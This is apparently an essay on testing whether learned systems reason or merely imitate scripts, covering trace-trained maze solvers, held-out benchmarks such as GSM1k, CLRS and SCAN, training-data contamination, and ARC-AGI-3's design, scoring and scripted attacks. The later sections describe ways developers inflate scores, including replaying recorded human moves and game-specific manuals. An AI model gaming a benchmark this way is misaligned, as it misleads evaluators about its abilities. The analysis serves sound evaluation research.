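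In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size and tested it on positions very different from those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves, and it found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. They also tested it on variants including Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. In these variants, the transformer adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search.

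These tests show that the network learned how pieces move in a form that applies well beyond familiar positions. They do not show it generalizing further than a chess engine, whose rules for moving a bishop work wherever the bishop starts. In Chess960, the search programs handled the changed starting positions better than the network did.

Stockfish does not cover changed rules, such as a knight that moves three squares and then one, but such a change would be an unfair test of a network whose only input is a board, because the board does not show the new rule. It would also be an unfair test of the key-and-door network if that network cannot see the example moves. Testers need to confirm that the change was visible in the input before they count a failure as evidence of imitation.

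### Learning from the steps of a search

Researchers who clone a script usually record only its actions. Some also record a trace of the calculation that produced them, so a network might learn the procedure as well as its output.

The script is often A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. At each step, A* explores the unexplored position with the lowest value of *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of reaching the position and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. It then adds the neighbouring positions to its list of positions to explore. If *h* never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects is a shortest one. The trace lists each position as A* adds or explores it, with its two costs.

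Lehnert and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers to solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, by writing out an A* trace followed by the solution. Their A* implementation broke ties at random, so the same puzzle could have traces of different lengths. They then had the trained network attempt each puzzle several times, trained it further on the short traces that ended in an optimal solution, and repeated the process.

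The resulting system, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* implementation it was trained on. It was less reliable at finding optimal solutions, because A* with a suitable estimate solves every puzzle optimally if it has enough time. Using fewer steps also does not mean using less computation, since a transformer does a great deal of arithmetic to write a single step of the trace.

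Lehnert and colleagues found that networks that wrote traces outperformed networks 5 to 10 times larger that predicted the solution directly. One natural explanation is that the traces taught the smaller networks to search.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tests this explanation. The researchers trained transformers on mazes with A* traces and wrote a program to check whether each step of a trace followed A*. Even transformers trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct route. The researchers then trained transformers on data that paired each maze with a trace unrelated to it but kept the correct route as the answer. These transformers solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct traces, and they did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

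If the correct traces had helped by teaching the networks to carry out A*, the corrupted ones should have ruined performance. *Position* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that traces may help by giving a network a consistent pattern to fit in the training data, whatever the pattern means. Writing any trace may also help by giving a network more computation before it has to answer.

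Networks can also get this benefit without traces. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) describes networks trained to predict several steps of the route at once instead of only the next one. On 30-by-30 mazes, one such network with 8 million weights reached 85.5% accuracy, while a network nearly twice the size trained in the usual way reached 13.3%. The smaller network also compared favourably with those that Lehnert and colleagues had trained with traces on the same number of mazes.

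So a network that writes A*-like steps and gets the right answer may not be using A*. This weakens the case that it has copied the script's procedure, but it does not show that the network reasons, because it could be using a third method that works only on mazes. Evidence from inside the network would help determine which method it uses. The finding comes from small networks trained on one kind of puzzle, and it may not apply to the written reasoning of large language models.

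The corrupted-trace experiment is a useful control for testing claims that a network learned a script's procedure from its traces. Testers can train a second network on mismatched traces and compare it with the first. The comparison should include larger and differently built mazes, since two methods that agree on ordinary mazes may give different results on these.

### When the learner beats the script

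A learner can outscore the script it was trained on by averaging out the script's random mistakes, without having any ability that the script lacks.

Suppose that, at every fork in the key-and-door game, the script picks the right door 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong doors at random. A perfect clone gives the right door a probability of 0.7. If the clone chooses doors according to its probabilities, it is right 70% of the time, like the script. If it always takes the most probable door, it is right every time, even though it was trained only on the script's choices.

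Cloning does not always produce such a gain. Tuyls and colleagues also trained clones on eight Atari games, using other neural networks as teachers. As the clones grew, their scores levelled off at their teachers' average.

To test whether averaging could explain a learner's lead over its script, testers run the script several times at each decision and take its most common choice. With 11 independent runs, a script that is right 70% of the time will produce a most common choice that is right at least 92% of the time. A learner that scores 90% has beaten the script but not this vote, so averaging is enough to explain its lead. If the script makes no random choices, testers can instead compare the learner with the script running a longer search. In chess, for example, they could compare a network with Stockfish's judgements after a long search as well as with those from the brief searches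 it learned from.

Selecting the training data can have a similar effect. If researchers discard the games that the script lost, the clone learns only from the script's better games. Searchformer learned in a similar way from the shorter of its own attempts. To see whether it had found a better way to search or only better ways to break ties, testers could give A* a few sensible tie-breaking rules and count A*'s steps again.

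Noise can also mislead testers who look at the forks the script got wrong. If they run the noisy script once and test the learner on the forks where it failed, even an equally noisy copy will get 70% of them right, as would a second run of the script. Testers should therefore use forks where the script fails repeatedly. If the script gets a fork right 70% of the time, the chance that it fails there 10 times in a row is only about 6 in a million.

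Error consistency, measured by kappa, should also be compared with its maximum, which falls when the two accuracies differ. If the script scores 90% and the learner 95%, chance agreement is 86% and the highest possible agreement is 95%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.09/0.14, or about 0.64. A kappa close to that limit means that the script also fails on nearly all the cases the learner gets wrong, as one would expect from a copy with some of the noise removed.

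Cases that the script always gets wrong, or cannot represent at all, are more informative. For example, a script that stores keys as red, blue or green cannot handle a purple one. If the network was trained only on the script's games, a success with purple keys cannot be a copied answer, though the network could have succeeded by luck because it ignores colour. If developers also trained the network on other material, testers have to check that material for purple keys.

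Mistakes that the script repeats allow a sharper test. Suppose the script always opens the nearest door, and in some levels this traps the player. Every recording of such a level shows the wrong choice, so a clone should fail more of these levels as it gets better at predicting the script. If it starts to solve more of them, better copying cannot be the reason. Testers can then move the trap, the exit and the other doors to find out whether the network chooses doors by their consequences or only avoids the nearest one.

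## Building held-out tests

A purple key is a held-out item designed for one known script. When testers do not know what a system may have copied, they need a more systematic way to choose what to withhold.

Sorting is a convenient example because the script is short and always right. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and moves it left until the number before it is no larger. Suppose a network learned from recordings of insertion sort on lists of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 100. The table lists six kinds of held-out test for this network, roughly in order of how much they withhold, each with an imitator that would still pass it.

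| Withheld | Example | Who still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items from the same source | New lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 100 | A network that has stored which number is larger for all 4,950 pairs |
| New values | Lists of 16 numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 | A fixed series of comparisons that works only for 16 places |
| Larger sizes | Lists of 64 numbers | An exact copy of insertion sort |
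| New combinations | Words in reverse alphabetical order, after training on words in alphabetical order and on numbers in both orders | A script with one setting for the type of item and another for the direction |
| New rules | An order invented for the test and shown only through examples | A program that tries a long list of possible orders, if the new one is on it |
| New task families | Packing boxes into a van | A collection of scripts, if one of them covers packing |

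An exact copy of insertion sort passes the first three tests, because insertion sort works for numbers of any size and lists of any length. Those tests can expose memorisation or bad copying, but they cannot distinguish an accurate copy from general reasoning.

### Freshly written problems

New test items from the same source as the existing ones mainly test for memorised answers. GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021, so later language models may have trained on its answers. To test for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

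The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The problem writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, and the researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models with training data from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets. This check is especially useful because those models could not have memorised the old problems.

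Some other models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Chance alone does not explain a drop that large, because on 1,205 problems a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score within about 2.6 points of it 95% of the time. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But the leading models showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorised answers cannot account for most of its score.

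*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a gap can have other causes. The new problems may be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or a model may have adapted to GSM8k's style of wording. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides separate evidence of leakage. Across four small models, a statistical contamination test flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8k problems. When the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators but kept the wording and numbers, the test flagged none.

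By June 2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8k, so problems of this kind no longer separate strong models well.

Keeping new test items out of training data takes care. Zhang and colleagues did not publish GSM1k at first, but they had to send the problems to companies' servers to test commercial models, so they also kept a few problems that they sent to nobody. A company's stated training cutoff is not a reliable guide to what a model has seen. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025, six months before that year's International Physics Olympiad, but Google released it seven months after the event. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) calls it "too optimistic" to conclude from the cutoff that the model never saw the exam. It is safer to write the items after the model's release.

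### Larger sizes

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) tests whether networks can apply a procedure to larger inputs than they trained on. It covers 30 textbook algorithms, including insertion sort and three other sorting methods. For each algorithm, a network trains on 1,000 runs with 16 items and is then tested on inputs with 64. During training it can learn from "hints", which are traces of the algorithm's intermediate states. For the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the hints for insertion sort represent [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], then [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], then [2, 3, 4, 5, 1], and finally the sorted list.

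One type of network scored above 90% on nearly every algorithm at 16 items but averaged 45% at 64. The best type averaged 51% at 64 items, but only 15% on the four sorting algorithms.

Specialised networks have since nearly solved the benchmark. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) gives the previous best average as 96.64%, achieved by FloydNet, which used hints for some tasks. Mohsenvand's own network averages 97.20% after learning all 30 tasks from final answers alone. Choosing a setting for each task raises the average to 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results, so this figure does not come from a fully held-out test.

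Even a perfect score on larger inputs does not show which procedure a network uses. *FloydNet* (2026) reports internal states that line up with those of a textbook algorithm, but cautions that this does not establish that the network executes the algorithm faithfully. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found that the standard CLRS network does not follow insertion sort. They decoded an answer from the network's internal state after every step. By step 4, it was already the sorted list in 32 of 64 cases, but insertion sort never finished before step 14.

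Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a network whose structure closely follows insertion sort. After training only on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128. It does this by faithfully copying the insertion sort script, and it needed detailed supervision of the script's inner loop to learn to sort even lists of 16. Its perfect score is good evidence that it executes insertion sort reliably, but doesn't show whether it could do anything else.

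A system can reproduce the script's trace on small inputs and still fail on large ones. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a network that matched every training hint for a graph search. On graphs outside its training range, it marked nodes as reached before the search reached them.

Testers also need to check what else changes with size. CLRS links each pair of points in a graph with a fixed probability, so a point in a 64-point graph has about four times as many neighbours as one in a 16-point graph. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) tested changes in graph size and number of neighbours separately and found that accuracy was lowest when both changed together. Similarly, in sorting, a random list of 16 numbers from 1 to 100 contains about one pair of equal numbers on average, while a list of 64 contains about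 20. A network that handles ties badly would do worse on the longer lists for that reason alone. Using lists without repeats at both lengths would remove this difference.

### New combinations

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how much a result can depend on which items testers withhold from training. In their test, SCAN, a network must translate commands into actions, such as "jump left" into a left turn and a jump. A small grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands. They trained many kinds of recurrent network, the main type used for language at the time, and withheld commands in four ways.

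| Withheld commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination that uses "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination that uses "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "jump" by itself, as well as "walk twice" and "run twice", but almost none could carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because they had already seen the left-turn action combined with others in commands such as "walk left". When training included 32 combinations with "jump", accuracy on the rest rose to 88.4%.

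The random split was an easy test because nearly every part of a withheld command also appeared in training. One network scored about 93% on it after training on only 4% of the commands. Tests that hold out items at random from a set with few underlying rules are often easy for the same reason.

SCAN's harder splits have problems too. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to Lake and Baroni, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) noted that the length split also keeps every command of the form "walk around left thrice" out of training, and that about 80% of the test commands contain this pattern. A low score on the length split could therefore reflect the unfamiliar pattern as well as the unfamiliar length.

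Later systems solved SCAN in two different ways. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), several programs reached 100% by inferring the grammar's rules in symbolic form. Language models solved it with a better prompt. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% with a standard prompt and 99.7% with newer methods.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes one of these methods, which has the model break a command into shorter ones and translate those first. The prompt needs only 14 examples, less than 0.1% of the training data that earlier approaches used. However, the examples show the model how to break up a command, which is much of what the test was meant to measure. The model also wrote its answers in a compact Python notation that a hand-written program expanded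 into actions. The expansion matters less, since the researchers showed that a model could nearly always do it too. But people supplied the pattern for splitting commands, so a tester should count the splitting as part of the harness.

### Tests written by a program

A program can generate new items for every test, so there is no fixed set of answers to leak. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes simple calculations from GSM8k and changes the rules of arithmetic. There are nine changes, such as making "+" mean multiplication, reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to every result. A random seed selects the calculations and details such as the constant. The model either reads a description of the new rule or has to infer it from up to 512 worked examples.

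Ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer to about 20% of the questions. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 if "+" means multiplication. The baseline for a model that has to infer the rule is therefore about 20%. GPT-5 scored 74% with 8 examples and 88% with 512. Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, scored 51% with 512 examples.

Some of the errors come from familiar rules interfering with new ones. Qwen2.5 72B scored about 45% with 512 examples when operators stood for other operators, but 99.6% when meaningless letters stood for the operators. A low score on a new rule may therefore mean that a model has trouble suppressing a familiar rule, even though it can learn an unfamiliar one.

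The number of examples matters too, because a few examples may fit several rules. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to check whether an answer marked wrong followed from a rule that fitted all the examples shown. Counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 points when it had one example, but by almost nothing when it had 16 or more.

The generator is a script, and a system can learn its regularities. A new seed changes the calculations and constants in MatheMagic but not the list of nine rules. A programmer who knew the list could write a script that tries each rule, finds the constant that fits the examples and applies whichever rule reproduces them all. That script would probably score close to 100%.

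To test whether a model can handle new rules, testers have to withhold entire rules from training. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training a smaller Qwen model on eight rules and testing it on the ninth. Its accuracy on the withheld rule often fell, by 25.5 points for swapped digits. The main exception was the rule that reverses the sign of every result, on which accuracy rose by 31.3 points. Training on the generator's output did not teach this model to infer rules in general. A larger model, or one trained on hundreds of rules instead of eight, might do better.

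*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gets more variety by having a language model invent the rules. The model writes each rule as a Python function and a second function that undoes it. A program runs both and rejects the rule if the second function fails to recover the original input. Other models then filter out trivial puzzles and write new inputs for the remaining rules. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 14 models tested, solved 40.9% of the 1,054 puzzles. On a subset, people scored 68.5% and the best model 39.8%.

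Ma and colleagues prove that a rule that passes this check gives every input exactly one correct output. But they acknowledge that several rules can fit the same examples. Some answers marked wrong may therefore follow from a reasonable alternative rule, as in MatheMagic with one example. Testers could reduce this problem by adding examples until people working independently reach the same answer.

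A2RBench's generator has regularities as well. It uses 20 ARC rules as inspiration and accepts only rules that another function can undo. It could never produce sorting, for example, because [3, 1, 2] and [2, 3, 1] both become [1, 2, 3], and no function can recover the original list from the result. A system that had learned that every rule is reversible could ignore all rules that lose information. The ability of the model that writes the rules also limits the puzzles. Most tested models did better on three-dimensional puzzles than on two-dimensional ones, apparently because the rule-writing models used simpler logic in three dimensions.

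Testers can measure how much of a puzzle generator a system has learned by also testing it on puzzles that people wrote by hand in the same format. If training on generated puzzles raises the system's score on new generated puzzles but not on the hand-written ones, it has mostly learned the generator.

### How a private set can fail

Secrecy keeps the exact items out of training data, but a system can still be trained on very similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2. One is fully private. The organisers use the other to test commercial models, so its puzzles have passed through companies' servers and might have leaked.

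The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models have practised on millions of generated puzzles, which would cast doubt on scores from both sets. Its main published evidence comes from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and referred to magenta as 6. ARC uses the same digits for those colours. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, since the model is unlikely to have matched both colours by chance.

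The model's knowledge of the colour code is much weaker evidence that it practised on dense samples of generated puzzles. The colour code is public, and a model could learn it from the original puzzles or from software written to display them, so it would probably know the code whether or not it had practised on generated puzzles. Knowing the code also doesn't suggest that any private puzzle leaked. When it first made the argument, ARC Prize (2025) said that it could not tell whether the overfitting was intentional and was unsure how much the overfitting had helped.

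Generated puzzles seem useful for training. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the 2025 competition used them heavily. But the winning system also trained further during the test, so we can't tell from its score how much the generated puzzles contributed.

A direct test would need two new private sets that untrained people find equally hard, one in ARC's usual style and one in an unfamiliar style. If a model did much better on the first, practice would probably explain the difference. The foundation now recommends that private sets differ systematically from anything public, as the private set of ARC-AGI-3 does.

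### Unsolved problems

Withholding a whole task family from a model that trained on much of the internet is even harder. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) notes that fully out-of-distribution tasks are difficult even to construct for such models. Unsolved problems partly avoid this difficulty, because their solutions cannot have been in the training data.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The permanent of a matrix is a sum with the same terms as the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, whereas the determinant needs only polynomially many.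 Researchers had long expected this result, so a correct guess would have been no evidence of reasoning. The held-out item was the proof, and Lean, a proof checker, can verify versions of both proofs.

A system may have taken the method for a proof from somewhere even if the proof is too new to have been in its training data. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a dispute about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

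Checking the proof cannot settle whether the agents or people found the method, because the proof is correct either way. If the agents found it themselves, the result is evidence that they can devise a new approach, but if people supplied it, the result shows only that the agents could carry out a very difficult plan. Testers who want to use an open problem as a held-out item should therefore record in advance what the system's developers know about promising approaches, and keep every prompt and log from the attempt.

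An AI system that is the first to prove a result may still be using a scripted method. In 1996, EQP, a theorem prover hand-written by William McCune, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by searching through logical deductions. A solution to an open problem is better evidence of general reasoning if existing provers fail on the problem even with far more time.

Companies have much more reason to announce the problems their systems solve than the ones they don't. Solving three problems is stronger evidence of ability if the system tried 10 than if it tried 3,000, so testers should choose the problems before the attempts begin and report every result.

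Success on open problems in one field also gives little information about other fields. ARC Prize argues that AI systems can reliably automate tasks when the underlying model knows enough about the subject and the task provides feedback that a system can check. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well because it has a large literature and programs that can verify proofs. A system that proves a famous theorem might still do badly at an unfamiliar game with no instructions or stated goal.

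## How ARC-AGI-3 was designed, defended and solved

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 unfamiliar games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the benchmark so that a program written in advance would fail, and released it in March 2026. The best model scored 0.5% at release, and another scored 100% in November.

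Each of the ARC Prize Foundation's games appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes a move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game ls20, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player moves around a map to bring a symbol to an object, and has to transform the symbol on the way so that it matches. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

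The designers wanted outside knowledge to be of little use, so they relied only on basic notions, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall and some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". The key-and-door game would break these rules, since anyone who recognises a key already knows what to try. The games' public names are four-character codes because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

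### Safeguards against scripts

The foundation published only 25 of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, it keeps two sets hidden: 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 "fully private" games for its annual competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers far more material to prepare with.

The private games are also harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so a script fitted to the public games should be of little use on the private ones. But these differences also make public and private scores hard to compare. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The gap could be due to overfitting or to the difference in difficulty.

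To exclude lucky wins, the foundation ran random play for up to a million steps. It also mapped the states a player could reach in a level and used the map to estimate a random player's chance of winning, which could be no higher than 1 in 10,000. First levels are evidently exempt, because the foundation gives the chance for the first level of ls20 as 1 in 355 and accepts occasional lucky wins at that stage. Such wins add little to the score, since the first of ls20's seven levels counts for only 1/28 of the game's total.

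This limit rules out blind guessing but not organised search. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the top two programs both used search. StochasticGoose, which came first with a score of 12.58%, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those more often. It used 255,964 actions. Blind Squirrel, which came second with 6.71%, kept a map of the states it had visited and avoided actions that led in circles or did nothing. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games had been too easy to solve by brute force.

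The designers also wanted the games to differ enough that one script could not cover many of them. They asked whether a single program could solve two games and be at most half the combined length of the two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar.

This test is lenient enough to allow games that share most of their mechanics, though it catches near-copies. Suppose two games each need a 200-line solution, and the solutions have 150 lines in common. A combined program needs 250 lines, which is 37.5% shorter than 400, so the games count as different. If both separate solutions are as short as possible, no program that solves both games can be shorter than the longer of the two. The test can then reject a pair only if one program of that same minimum length solves both games.

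People also had to be able to finish the games. The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games and kept only games that at least two people finished on first seeing them, usually out of about ten. This helps to exclude games that are hard for the wrong reasons, such as confusing graphics. But even if only one person in ten could finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it is

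1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. It is therefore fairly typical for a person to fail one of these games, and the private games are harder.

### How the scoring works

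The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number a person needed the first time they saw it. Reasoning and tool calls that do not affect the game do not count as actions, but every move the agent makes to experiment in the game does.

For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the agent's number of actions. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the median. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the middle two. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level then earns

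*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An agent earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish and cannot reach the next one. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. This score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the plain average of all the game scores.

The foundation explains the method with a five-level game, although real games have more levels. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last.

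| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent earns 4.75 of 15 points, or about 32%. The limit for completing four levels is 10/15, or about 67%, so it doesn't reduce the agent's score.

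Under the preview's rules, which used *h*/*a* without squaring it and weighted every level equally, the same play would have scored (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5, or 60%, almost twice as much. PyPI's *arc-agi* (2026), the page for the benchmark's software, dates both changes to 9 March 2026, about two weeks before launch. Squaring penalizes the kind of search that won the preview, because an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person now scores 1% for the level instead of 10%.

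At launch, the second-best of the people tested set the baseline, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median one and raised the limit to 115%. It changed the baseline because it had found a level where an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions, so one lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. It raised the limit because it had seen players beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

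### An inconsistency in the cap

The foundation's paper gives a different formula for the level score, min(1.15, *h*/*a*)². This squares the 1.15 as well, so a level could earn up to 1.3225, or 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as do the scoring documentation and ARC Prize's software changelog, so the exponent in the formula is probably misplaced.

The difference matters for scores near 100%. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, in which 15 points is a score of 100%. If the maximum is 1.15, those levels bring 11.5 points, and the agent needs 3.5 of the 5 points for the last level. It can get them while taking about 20% more actions than the human baseline. If the maximum were 1.3225, it could take 68% more and still score 100%.

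Under either formula, an agent can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. ARC Prize is therefore wrong to say, in its account of its human tests, that a score of 100% means an AI system matched or beat the baseline on every level of every game.

### Objections to the score

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the announcement: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 calls this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. momom2 objects that people score 100% by definition because they set the baseline, that the baseline is noisy, and that squaring penalises slower play for no good reason. momom2 estimates that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

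The objection about the human baseline is right. The baseline includes only people who completed a level, so those who got stuck don't lower it. Only two of 14 people finished bp35, so the slower of the two sets the baseline for its last level. The 40–80% estimate is rough, since momom2 read it off published graphs with help from an AI model, but it fits the 42% completion rate better than 100%. A fairer headline would have compared the models with the average score of everyone who played.

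Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.50%, mainly because it rarely completed levels. Squaring does not explain the models' low scores. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median on a level, so *h*/*a* is at least about 1/5 on any level an agent completes. Without the square, that level would earn at most about five times as much, and Opus 4.6 would have scored 2.5% at most.

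The limit on actions may have lowered some agents' scores more than the foundation estimates. The foundation calls the effect negligible because a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions earns less than 4% anyway. But an agent that is stopped on level 2 also can't play levels 3, 4 and 5. If it would have needed six times the human number of actions on level 2 and matched people on every other level, the limit cuts its score for the game from 87% to 7%. Running a sample of games without the limit would show how often agents recover after a slow level.

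### Scripted attacks on the public games

The foundation itself released the program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's recorded moves. It wanted to show what developers can achieve if they know the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what appears to be the same program at 95.3%. Either score would look like human-level play, although the program makes no decisions.

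The foundation calls it task-specific overfitting when developers build an agent with knowledge of particular games and then test it on those games. That knowledge can come from training, code or written advice. In Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, an agent using GPT-5.6 won every public level. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model from Google, then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The second result shows that Gemini could follow the manuals, but reveals little about whether it could have worked out the games by itself.

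Other public scores came from agents that worked out much of their solution during play. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. It reached about 99%, but they reran every game that scored below 80% with another model and kept the better result. The system therefore got a second chance at its lowest-scoring games, whereas the human baseline comes from first attempts. The foundation excludes public scores from its official leaderboard because of such problems and because developers can study the public games.

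Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Developers might train a model on many generated games, as the foundation believes happened with its grid puzzles, or put advice such as "look for a shape that matches the one in the corner" into the harness. An agent prepared this way could do well even on private games that neither it nor its developers had seen. AlexNot, the search program for ARC-AGI-2, is similarly prepared for its whole domain.

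To see how much such preparation helps on other games, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. One harness, by Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

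The foundation infers from TR87 that Opus could see the grid and use the controls well enough to win, which seems right. It also infers that a harness's gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The two results don't support this well, because the researchers had seen neither game and the harness helped a lot on one of them. BP35 is also much harder for people. 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

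The community leaderboard lists an agent by the same team at 50.2% on the public set. If the team built that agent using only the same three games, the agent must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22, even if it scored 100% on all three. A harness with general tools can evidently help with some new games but not others.

The TR87 result supports the foundation's decision to keep such harnesses off its official leaderboard, because it shows how much people's work on a harness can add to a model's score. At launch, the foundation gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. It tested only models that, as far as it knew, nobody had prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3. But it cannot inspect a company's training data, so it has to rely partly on trust.

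### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores from July onwards. The table adds two earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
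| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

The jump between July and September exaggerates the models' progress, because the last four scores come from harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

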